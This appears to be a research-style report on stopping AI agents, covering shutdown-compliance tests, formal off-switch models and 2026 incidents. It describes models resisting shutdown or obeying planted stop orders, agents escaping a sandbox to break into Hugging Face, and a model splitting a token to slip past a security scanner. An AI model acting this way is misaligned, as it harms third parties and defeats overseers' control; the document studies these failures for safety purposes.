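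The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with an AI assistant). They tested seven models at ten points in each recording with six different requests, for a total of 63,000 tests. This table shows the share of requests, across all seven models, that a model did not comply with, meaning that it postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

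| Reason given for stopping | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a direct request | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| A human overseer wants an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| A system failure elsewhere needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| A scheduler has issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| The team has cancelled the task | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
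| The agent has used 95% of its budget | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

Results varied more between models than between requests. In the next table, the first three columns of figures again show failures to comply. The last two show how often the model clearly chose to stop on Terminal-Bench, first with the signature check, then without it in a smaller set of about 300 tests per model.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Clear stops, with check | Clear stops, without check |
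|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% | 77.0% |

A low rate of non-compliance does not always mean a high rate of stopping. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek failed to comply with 8.5% of requests but clearly stopped in response to only 71.5%. In the remaining 20%, its answer was empty, malformed or inconclusive. A firm that relies on the agent to stop itself should look at the rate of clear stops. Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature. DeepSeek stopped less often, perhaps because the check made the required answer more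 complicated.

Some models often obey stop orders regardless of who wrote them. The researchers also planted 32 stop orders per model, without a signature check, in files and data the agent read during its work. Gemini obeyed 26 of them and Grok 15, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. If the firm's auditor behaved like Gemini in this test, a fraudulent supplier might be able to switch it off with a line in an invoice.

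A model might behave better because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, rather than asking the tested models. With the shutdown request included, the average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real work. But the SWE-chat recordings had scored only 0.43 before the request was added, so the request made them look much more like tests.

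The tests begin when the request arrives. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would pass them all.

### Finishing the task or staying in existence

An agent that refuses to stop may value its own continuation, may be playing a character who does, or may be too focused on the task. The reason affects when a threat of shutdown could work. If the agent has a stable preference for continuing, the threat could work in every task. If it is playing a character, that preference may disappear when the wording of the prompt changes. If it is only focused on the task, it has nothing to lose once the task is over.

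The reasons models gave for not complying in the shutdown tests mostly concerned the task or the request. On SWE-chat, models put the task first in 26% of non-compliant responses, called the request suspicious in 21% and said the work was nearly finished in 8%. On Terminal-Bench, they called the request suspicious in 39%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in just over half. Doubt about who sent the request does not explain every case, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed the signature.

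The models may still have objected to shutdown itself. The AI system that sorted their stated reasons had no category for self-preservation, so it would have put any such objection under another heading. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones.

The differences between the requests are better evidence. Cancelling the task produced the least resistance in all three collections, as one would expect if the models resisted in order to finish it. Cancellation required the agent to shut down just as completely as the other requests did. This evidence is not conclusive, because the requests differed in other ways too, and the emergency halt produced almost as little resistance on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and the models said in more of the later responses that the work was nearly done.

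Other experiments count against a stable preference. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested wrote better when the prompt called them world-class, but not when it offered them something they had chosen. In the experiments on models sparing other models, Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown far more often when another model was present, which is hard to explain if it simply wanted to continue. The distinction matters less for stopping an agent, because one that carries on with a payment does as much damage whether it is playing a part or fears for its existence.

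### A stake that motivates and still lets the agent stop

A developer might give an AI agent a stake in continuing to operate, but a capable agent might also acquire one without anyone intending it. Theorists argue that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, as Biyani and colleagues recount. Kolt worried that an agent with such a stake would have a reason to resist shutdown, and the effort condition shows how serious this problem is.

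Let L be what the agent loses if the firm stops it. As before, c is the cost of careful work and q the chance of detection, so the threat works if qL is at least c. When an order to stop arrives, suppose that resisting costs the agent r and succeeds with probability s. The agent complies if sL is no more than r. A stake that motivates the agent and still leaves it willing to stop must satisfy

c/q ≤ L ≤ r/s.

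With the auditor's figures, c is 1 and q is 5.6%, so the stake L has to be at least 18. If resisting reduces the agent's payoff by 5 and works half the time, the agent will resist whenever L is above 10, so no stake can be large enough without prompting resistance. If the firm raises q to 20%, any stake between 5 and 10 will do. The firm can therefore solve the problem by monitoring more, but the threat of shutdown was supposed to save it that expense.

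The upper limit probably falls as agents become more capable, because resistance becomes easier and more likely to succeed. If shutdown is also the only punishment for resisting, an agent that already faces shutdown has little more to lose by trying. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has an L of zero, so it has no reason to resist, but the threat doesn't motivate it either. Some formal designs for agents that accept shutdown are meant to produce this kind of indifference.

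### Training and selection in place of threats

One reply is that an agent indifferent to its own survival can work for something else. Promising it a reward does not seem to help, at least in the form researchers have tried. In experiments by Meincke and colleagues, offering tips worked no better than making threats, and Zhou and Ackerman's models did no better when promised outcomes they preferred. Asking for good work was much more effective, and it gives the agent no reason to resist being shut down.

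Training is a stronger reply because the developer changes the model directly, so the system does not have to know that its conduct has consequences. Training also changes the point at which the principal needs information. A human auditor may start to skim once the firm stops checking, but a trained model keeps its habits as long as nobody alters it. Because the developer planted the forgeries, it can score every verdict during training. The firm can then check less often for idleness, though it still has to check for mistakes.

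But training depends on accurate scoring. If the developer's graders accept a convincing forgery, they reward the model for accepting it too. A model might also learn to check invoices carefully only when they look like tests. And a developer who rewards finished work but never rewards a prompt stop could train an agent to put finishing the task ahead of stopping, which would fit some of the explanations models produced for carrying on. The obvious remedy for this is to include stop requests in the training.

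Some evidence suggests that developers can improve this behaviour. Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a plain request to stop, with no signature to check, during each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Kimi K2.6 failed to comply eight times and the later Kimi K3 twice. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed four times, and its successors Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never did. But Sonnet 5, from the same company, failed 22 times, so newer models are not necessarily safer. The numbers are small, and the comparison cannot show whether training on stop requests caused these differences.

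Selection requires even less of the system, and it is much faster with AI overseers than with human ones. It could take fifteen years to tell a human auditor who misses 20% of forgeries from one who misses 40%, but a firm can test an AI auditor on 100 forgeries in an afternoon. If the firm rejects any model that misses 30 or more, it will wrongly reject a model with a 20% miss rate about 1% of the time and wrongly keep one with a 40% miss rate about 1.5% of the time, provided the misses are independent.

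The firm can therefore use its termination right to get a better AI auditor even if the prospect of termination does not change how the current one behaves. The firm should repeat the test when criminals change their methods, because the prospect of replacement will not make the auditor look for the new methods.

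## Formal models of AI shutdown and the attention they assume

An AI agent that wants to keep running has a reason to resist shutdown, while one that is indifferent to stopping can't be deterred by the threat of it. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to avoid this problem by modeling agents that would accept shutdown for other reasons, or would at least leave the off switch alone. The owner of such an agent could interrupt it without relying on threats, but she would still have to know when to do so. Each model therefore assumes something about what the human can see and when, and that assumption determines how much monitoring the switch can replace.

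### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that aims to satisfy its owner's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can take an action immediately without consulting the owner, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the owner either allows the action or switches the machine off.

For example, suppose a purchasing agent finds a large batch of discounted stock. Buying it is worth either +4 or −6 to the firm, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Buying at once is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the owner knows the true value, she will approve the purchase when it is worth 4 and stop it when it is worth −6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average, so the agent waits.

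Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is fully informed and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The agent loses nothing it cares about when the owner switches it off, because she does so only when the action would have been a mistake. In this model, the agent therefore learns from a shutdown that it had misjudged what the owner wanted, and is not punished by it as an auditor is by dismissal.

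Now let the owner judge wrongly with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.5 × e × 6 = 2 − 5e.

At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth zero, the same as switching off. Above 40%, the agent switches itself off without asking, which is safe, but the firm misses the good purchases. If the two values are +6 and −4 instead, buying at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3 − 5e. The threshold is again 40%, but above it the agent buys the stock without asking.

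The owner also has to be more accurate when the agent is more confident. The table goes back to values of +4 and −6.

| Agent's confidence that the purchase is good | Value of buying at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 | 40% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 14.3% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

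Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But an agent can also be confident and wrong, which is when the firm most needs the switch. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that an agent of this kind may ignore instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about what people want.

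The game also assumes that asking requires no effort from the owner. If judging a purchase takes effort worth 0.1 to her, waiting at 99% confidence is worth at most 3.86, while buying at once is worth 3.9. An agent that shares her goals should then buy without asking.

A developer could make the agent less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the agent less valuable, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, since an agent that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

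In this model the owner does not have to watch for problems, because the agent brings each decision to her. But she has to know the value of every proposal before the agent acts on it. The agent must also have no other way to learn what she wants. If it has another way, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

### A human who sees less than the machine

An overseer often cannot see everything the agent has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the agent each only part of the information. In this model, they still share the same goals, and the human makes the best use of what she knows.

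In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

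| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user decides from her version number alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she approves. The average over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

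The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This gains 3 when the code is legacy and the version is 1.0, a case in which the user would have refused, and it raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do. An assistant that shares the user's goals exactly will therefore run the code without asking her half the time.

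If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the combinations that work. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if the human already knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. This condition is hard for a human overseer to meet, because she needs the agent's evidence, or a full account of it, before the agent acts.

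Garber and colleagues find cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often under the best arrangement. A limited communication channel can have the same effect. More information never lowers the best result the two can achieve, so the human may be less involved without the result getting worse. If a firm gave its overseer a better dashboard and the agent began asking less often, that alone would not show that control had deteriorated.

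The firm cannot easily tell this assistant from a bad one, because an agent with goals of its own would also sometimes skip approval and could give the same excuse.

### Following instructions or knowing when to stop

Carey and Everitt do not assume that the machine shares the human's goals or that the human chooses well. Their running example is a highly capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into not asking it to stop, or open a new window after she has asked. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

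- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any helpers it has started.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse on average than stopping it. The agent must not do anything that undermines this.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

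An agent that meets all three will not harm the human on average. The vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and the obedient agent stops, so it continues only when continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good for her as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would be at least neutral on average.

Vigilance depends on what the human knows, so it can require little of her. If a purchase has a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth −6, it is worth 3 on average. An owner who knows only these odds can approve every such purchase without looking and still count as vigilant, even though she stops none of the bad ones. To stop them, she needs information that distinguishes them from the good ones while she can still act on it.

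In another respect the standard is very strict, because it must be certain that the human is vigilant and that the agent obeys. The best models in the shutdown tests almost always complied, but the proof requires compliance every time. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. The agent has to stop only when the human asks, so she must be ready to ask whenever stopping becomes the better choice.

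Carey and Everitt also define "shutdown alignment", meaning that the agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. An agent that knows what the human wants could do this unsupervised. If it is unsure what she wants, it can treat her silence as a sign that nothing is wrong only if she would have spoken up otherwise. Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with this kind of uncertainty can be shutdown aligned only by making sure that the human is vigilant and then stopping when she asks. The conditions include that the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown and does not simply shut down every time.

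Shutdown alignment does not put the human in control. A chatbot could manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then do the opposite of what she asks. It would stop exactly when it should, but it would fail her if she came to care mainly about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that the system's obedience and the human's vigilance together protect her when her wishes change, as long as the change does not make her less vigilant.

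These definitions are hard to turn into a design. Vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values, and a developer who could write that down could build an agent to pursue it directly. Another approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But this gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed, and the agent may create helpers that keep running after it is shut down.

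Carey and Everitt suggest that AI advisers could help the human stay vigilant by debating the merits of the agent's plans. By using these advisers, the firm would be adding overseers to make the shutdown switch work.

### Deciding when to ask

Human attention is limited, so an agent that asks about everything is of little use. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an AI system and a human could learn to save attention for risky decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

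| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The action goes ahead | The human can change the action or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human cannot override an AI that chooses to act. They leave out this power on purpose, to study what would lead an AI to ask voluntarily. The off switch works only if the AI asks while the human is overseeing.

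Their main result requires two conditions. First, a single score must capture both sides' incentives, so that when either side changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. Game theorists call this a potential game. Second, the part of the human's payoff outside this score must not fall when the AI asks less often. If both conditions hold and the AI gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human is no worse off. Giving the two sides identical rewards is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the result true almost by definition.

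Overman and Bayati also consider a strict-shutdown version, in which the human overseer's only option is to switch the system off. Shutdown is worth nothing to either side, and being asked is a nuisance to her. Suppose she switches the system off half the times it asks, and each question lowers her payoff by 0.1. If the action is worth 2 to the AI and 3 to her, then compared with asking, acting without asking gives the AI 1 more and gives her 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 more. If the action is worth −6 to her, the AI still gains 1, but she loses 2.9.

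The strict-shutdown version rules out this bad case by assuming that the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. But people want an off switch largely because an AI may value an action that they do not.

Overman and Bayati treat such conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and they show that an approximate guarantee still holds when the conditions are slightly violated. But this guarantee can be loose. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by up to 0.1 per step, the human could lose the equivalent of 0.4 at every step.

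With shared rewards, the designer can penalise unsafe actions heavily and each question or act of oversight lightly. If safe behaviour is possible, some arrangement then avoids every unsafe action with as little oversight as possible. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, so someone must recognise the dangers before the agent starts work.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 144 simulated tasks with tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user has not said for how long. They used 114 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The trained AI asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The overseer looked 99.8% of the time at risky steps and 2.7% of the time at safe ones.

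This is good evidence that two systems can learn when to coordinate, but the "human" was also a language model, trained alongside the AI on the same rewards. A real overseer may be unavailable. If she looked at only half of the risky steps, about half of the AI's requests would go unanswered, and under the rules of the game those actions would go ahead. A firm could instead require the agent to stop until she answers, but then it would spend much of its time waiting.

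### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. He proves three theorems that show why such an agent is difficult to design.

His example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more to fewer. The agent has a short run if someone presses the button and a long run otherwise. In either case it discovers between zero and five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent considers a short run with three facts exactly as good as a long run with two. It must then prefer a long run with three facts to that short run, because it prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so in at least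 30 of the 36 pairs the agent cares whether someone presses the button.

Under conditions that mostly look harmless, an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to influence the button. A more patient agent will also sacrifice more of its current work to control the button later. This is a problem because an agent needs patience to be useful on long tasks.

Developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would give real assurance, because nobody can predict AI behaviour well enough to know whether the dislike is strong enough and covers every kind of interference.

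He is instead exploring agents that violate an assumption called completeness. Given any two outcomes, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or finds them equally good. But a person choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and still have none after the law firm offers another $100. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person had found the careers equally good, the extra $100 would have decided the choice. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes his proposal as an agent that would have preferences only between runs of the same length.

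Such an agent might still interfere with the button, since having no preference does not by itself prevent interference. But interference usually takes effort. Suppose the agent would find three facts in a short run and five in a long one, and blocking the button takes the time needed to find one fact. Blocking then leaves it with two or four. It does worse at either length, and it has no preference for a long run that could make up for this. An agent that avoids actions that are worse at every length will leave the button alone. This protection disappears if interference takes no effort or helps with the task.

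The main objection is that gaps make an agent exploitable. Someone could offer it a long run with three facts in place of a short run with five, and it might accept because it has no preference between the two. It might then accept a short run with four facts in place of the long run, so it would have swapped five facts for four in a run of the same length.

One reply is that the agent would refuse the second trade if it followed a rule never to accept anything worse than an option it has already given up. This seems a good answer, but the agent has to keep track of its past choices, and developers would have to train both the gaps and the rule into it.

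Even if this works, a person or a monitor must still discover the harm in time to press the button. The firm also could no longer use the threat of termination as an incentive, as with an agent that is indifferent to shutdown.

### Several agents and one switch

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that accept correction on their own will still do so when they work together. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for her decision. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the joint profit is 40% of what the first would have made alone plus 60% of what the second would have.

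Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. The table lists the first agent's expected profit, then the second's, when both are active. Scrapping a campaign is always worse for the agent that controls it.

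| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, the manager might approve only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39). The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both bypass the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

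The margins here are small. For an agent whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues show that it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how erratic the human is. In the advertising example σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and an expected profit of 0.48 is just below it.

If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, any number of agents that would each wait alone also wait together. But a small interaction between the actions can change this. For example, if an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum, then the first agent's action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts. This is above the limit, so the first agent no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining the values.

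This model requires even more of the human than the original game, because she has to know the value of every combination. She chooses among four combinations when two agents are waiting and 1,024 when ten are. She can judge the ten proposals separately if the value of a combination is the sum of the individual values. But if the proposals affect each other's value, judging them separately may lead her to approve ten campaigns that are each sensible alone but don't make sense together.

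The agents in the model decide at the same time and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that taking turns or talking might help the agents agree to wait, although an agent could also mislead the others. A simpler remedy is to give only the manager the credentials to launch a campaign. Neither agent could then launch first, but the manager would have to review every campaign herself.

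## Detection and delay when AI agents had to be stopped

A manager who approves every campaign can reject a bad one before it starts. Most people who use AI agents want them to work without such approval, so they will sometimes have to stop an agent that is already doing harm. Stopping the agent works even if it is indifferent to being stopped, but prevents only the harm it would have done afterwards. The value of stopping it therefore depends on how soon somebody notices the problem and acts.

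### The loss from delay

Suppose an agent's first harmful act causes a loss of A that nobody can undo, and further harm then builds up at h dollars an hour. If the firm takes T_d hours to detect the harm and T_s hours to stop the agent, the total loss is

L = A + h(T_d + T_s).

In the earlier example, the purchasing agent started paying a fraudulent supplier on Monday morning and an accountant discovered it on Friday. Suppose detection took 96 hours and the firm then needed 10 minutes to cut the agent off. The firm cannot recover the first payment of $20,000, and the later ones come to $500 an hour. It loses $68,083 in total, of which $48,083 depends on how long the agent kept paying.

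| | Time to detect | Time to stop | Time-dependent loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 96 hours | 10 minutes | $48,083 | |
| Instant switch | 96 hours | None | $48,000 | 0.2% |
| Faster detection | 1 hour | 10 minutes | $583 | 98.8% |
| Both | 1 hour | None | $500 | 99.0% |
| Very fast detection | 1 minute | 10 minutes | $92 | 99.8% |

An hour of harm costs the same whether it occurs before the firm notices the problem or while it is stopping the agent. Faster detection saves more than faster shutdown here only because detection took nearly all of the time. If the firm could detect the fraud within a minute, shutdown would account for most of the remaining delay, and an instant switch would save 91% of the remaining $92.

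The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. If the rate doubled every day, the last ten minutes would be the most harmful, but an instant switch would still prevent only about 0.5% of the harm in the original case.

Nothing in the table recovers the first $20,000, but the firm could recover it by holding every payment for a while before the bank sends it. A two-hour hold would be enough if detection took an hour. If detection took 96 hours, the hold would have to last more than four days, which many suppliers would refuse. Faster detection can therefore also reduce the irreversible part of the loss.

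### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some agents got out and looked for solutions to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13. The dates in the table below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and times are in UTC.

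| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through an internal OpenAI service | An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access at around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and decided that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Used the service so heavily that it failed | OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
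| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again, just after midnight on July 8 | OpenAI had resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| July 19 | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and blocked the test entirely |
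| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind most of the activity, then found and shut down one more version |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before the agents' developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort through security data. The system flagged the compromise by connecting several signals. Hugging Face closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked stolen credentials. This ended the intrusion but did not stop the agents, which were running elsewhere, and Hugging Face did not know whose they were.

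OpenAI could have halted the agents but did not know that it needed to. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Identifying the agents required information from both companies. OpenAI began stopping the runs six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, so its ability to shut down the agents played no part in ending the intrusion.

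Even two days was enough for serious damage. OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories, and copied files cannot be made secret again. The harm is limited because the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

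Hugging Face used AI to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours when it would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A firm that plans to use AI to investigate an incident should check beforehand that the model's safeguards won't block such requests.

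### Noticing a problem and deciding to stop

OpenAI had its first good chance to intervene on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Its monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day after the agents took control of the internal service. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They still advised against stopping the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report described several warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

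Detection time in the formula therefore has to run until somebody understands that the agent needs to be stopped, even if staff received an alert earlier and misread it.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5 and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked, but the agents found another way out by the start of July 8. Some of them had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, so they may have learned to look for such opportunities. If a firm doesn't find and fix the cause during a shutdown, the harm can resume as soon as it restarts the agents.

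On July 19, the delay in stopping mattered more. OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to begin halting the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and created a new administrator account. Some of the secrets gave access to OpenAI's monitoring tool. Those hours were about 2% of the total delay since the agents returned to the internet on July 8, but they were far more dangerous than an average period of the same length.

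OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. It aims for its monitoring system to notify them within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The company has not yet shown how often it meets these targets. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it already knew what the monitor had to find.

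Pausing when in doubt makes sense if a pause costs much less than the harm it could prevent. If pausing costs C and letting a real attack continue costs H, the firm should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds C/H. If a pause costs $10,000 and an attack would cost $1 million, any chance above 1% justifies pausing, so staff who wait until an attack seems likely will wait far too long.

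People can also fail to use a switch within reach even when they see the harm. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts train station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each passer-by may have expected someone else to act.

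Other cases in 2026 took longer to detect. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on June 18, but its developer learned of this only in August, and the government received a report on September 10. Detection therefore took at least six weeks, and ten minutes to stop an agent would be less than 0.02% of that time. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. It may have discovered the breaches before it announced them, so the three months or more between the first breach and the disclosure are an upper limit on the detection time. OpenAI also stopped a training run after an incident on September 20. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so it could stop the run without working out whose agent it was.

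### A pause followed by closer monitoring

OpenAI had already paused another system that year, and it has published the most detailed account of a developer using a pause and monitoring together. That account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, staff saw it behave in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

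In one case, a model was looking for faster ways to train a small language model for a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, so stopping the model could not undo the disclosure. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by an Anthropic model.

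In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when its code ran, so that the scanner would not find the whole token. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss this because each step may look harmless.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

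- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, which earlier versions had tended to forget.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To check the changes, OpenAI reran a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the missed actions as low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

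Two measures are complements if each is worth more when the other is present. Monitoring and shutdown are clearly complements compared with having neither. Suppose the fraudulent payments would go on for 30 days if nobody intervened. A monitor without a switch leaves all 720 hours of harm, and so does a switch without a monitor, because nobody has a reason to use it. Together, they reduce the harm to about 96 hours. Once a firm has both, cutting an hour from the detection time saves as much as cutting an hour from the stopping time.

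OpenAI's experience fits this account. Monitoring revealed the bad behaviour, the pause gave the company time to respond, and the new monitor could pause a session itself. But OpenAI was already monitoring the model's use before the pause, so the episode doesn't show how a pause would have worked without monitoring. Incidents could also have fallen because the model was retrained, users watched it more closely, or access stayed limited, even if the new monitor had caught nothing.

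The reruns are better evidence because OpenAI could see what the safeguards caught. But they covered only a few known failures, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The severity ratings also seem lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to end on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. A more informative test would rerun the same situations with only the new monitor, with only the retrained model, and with both.

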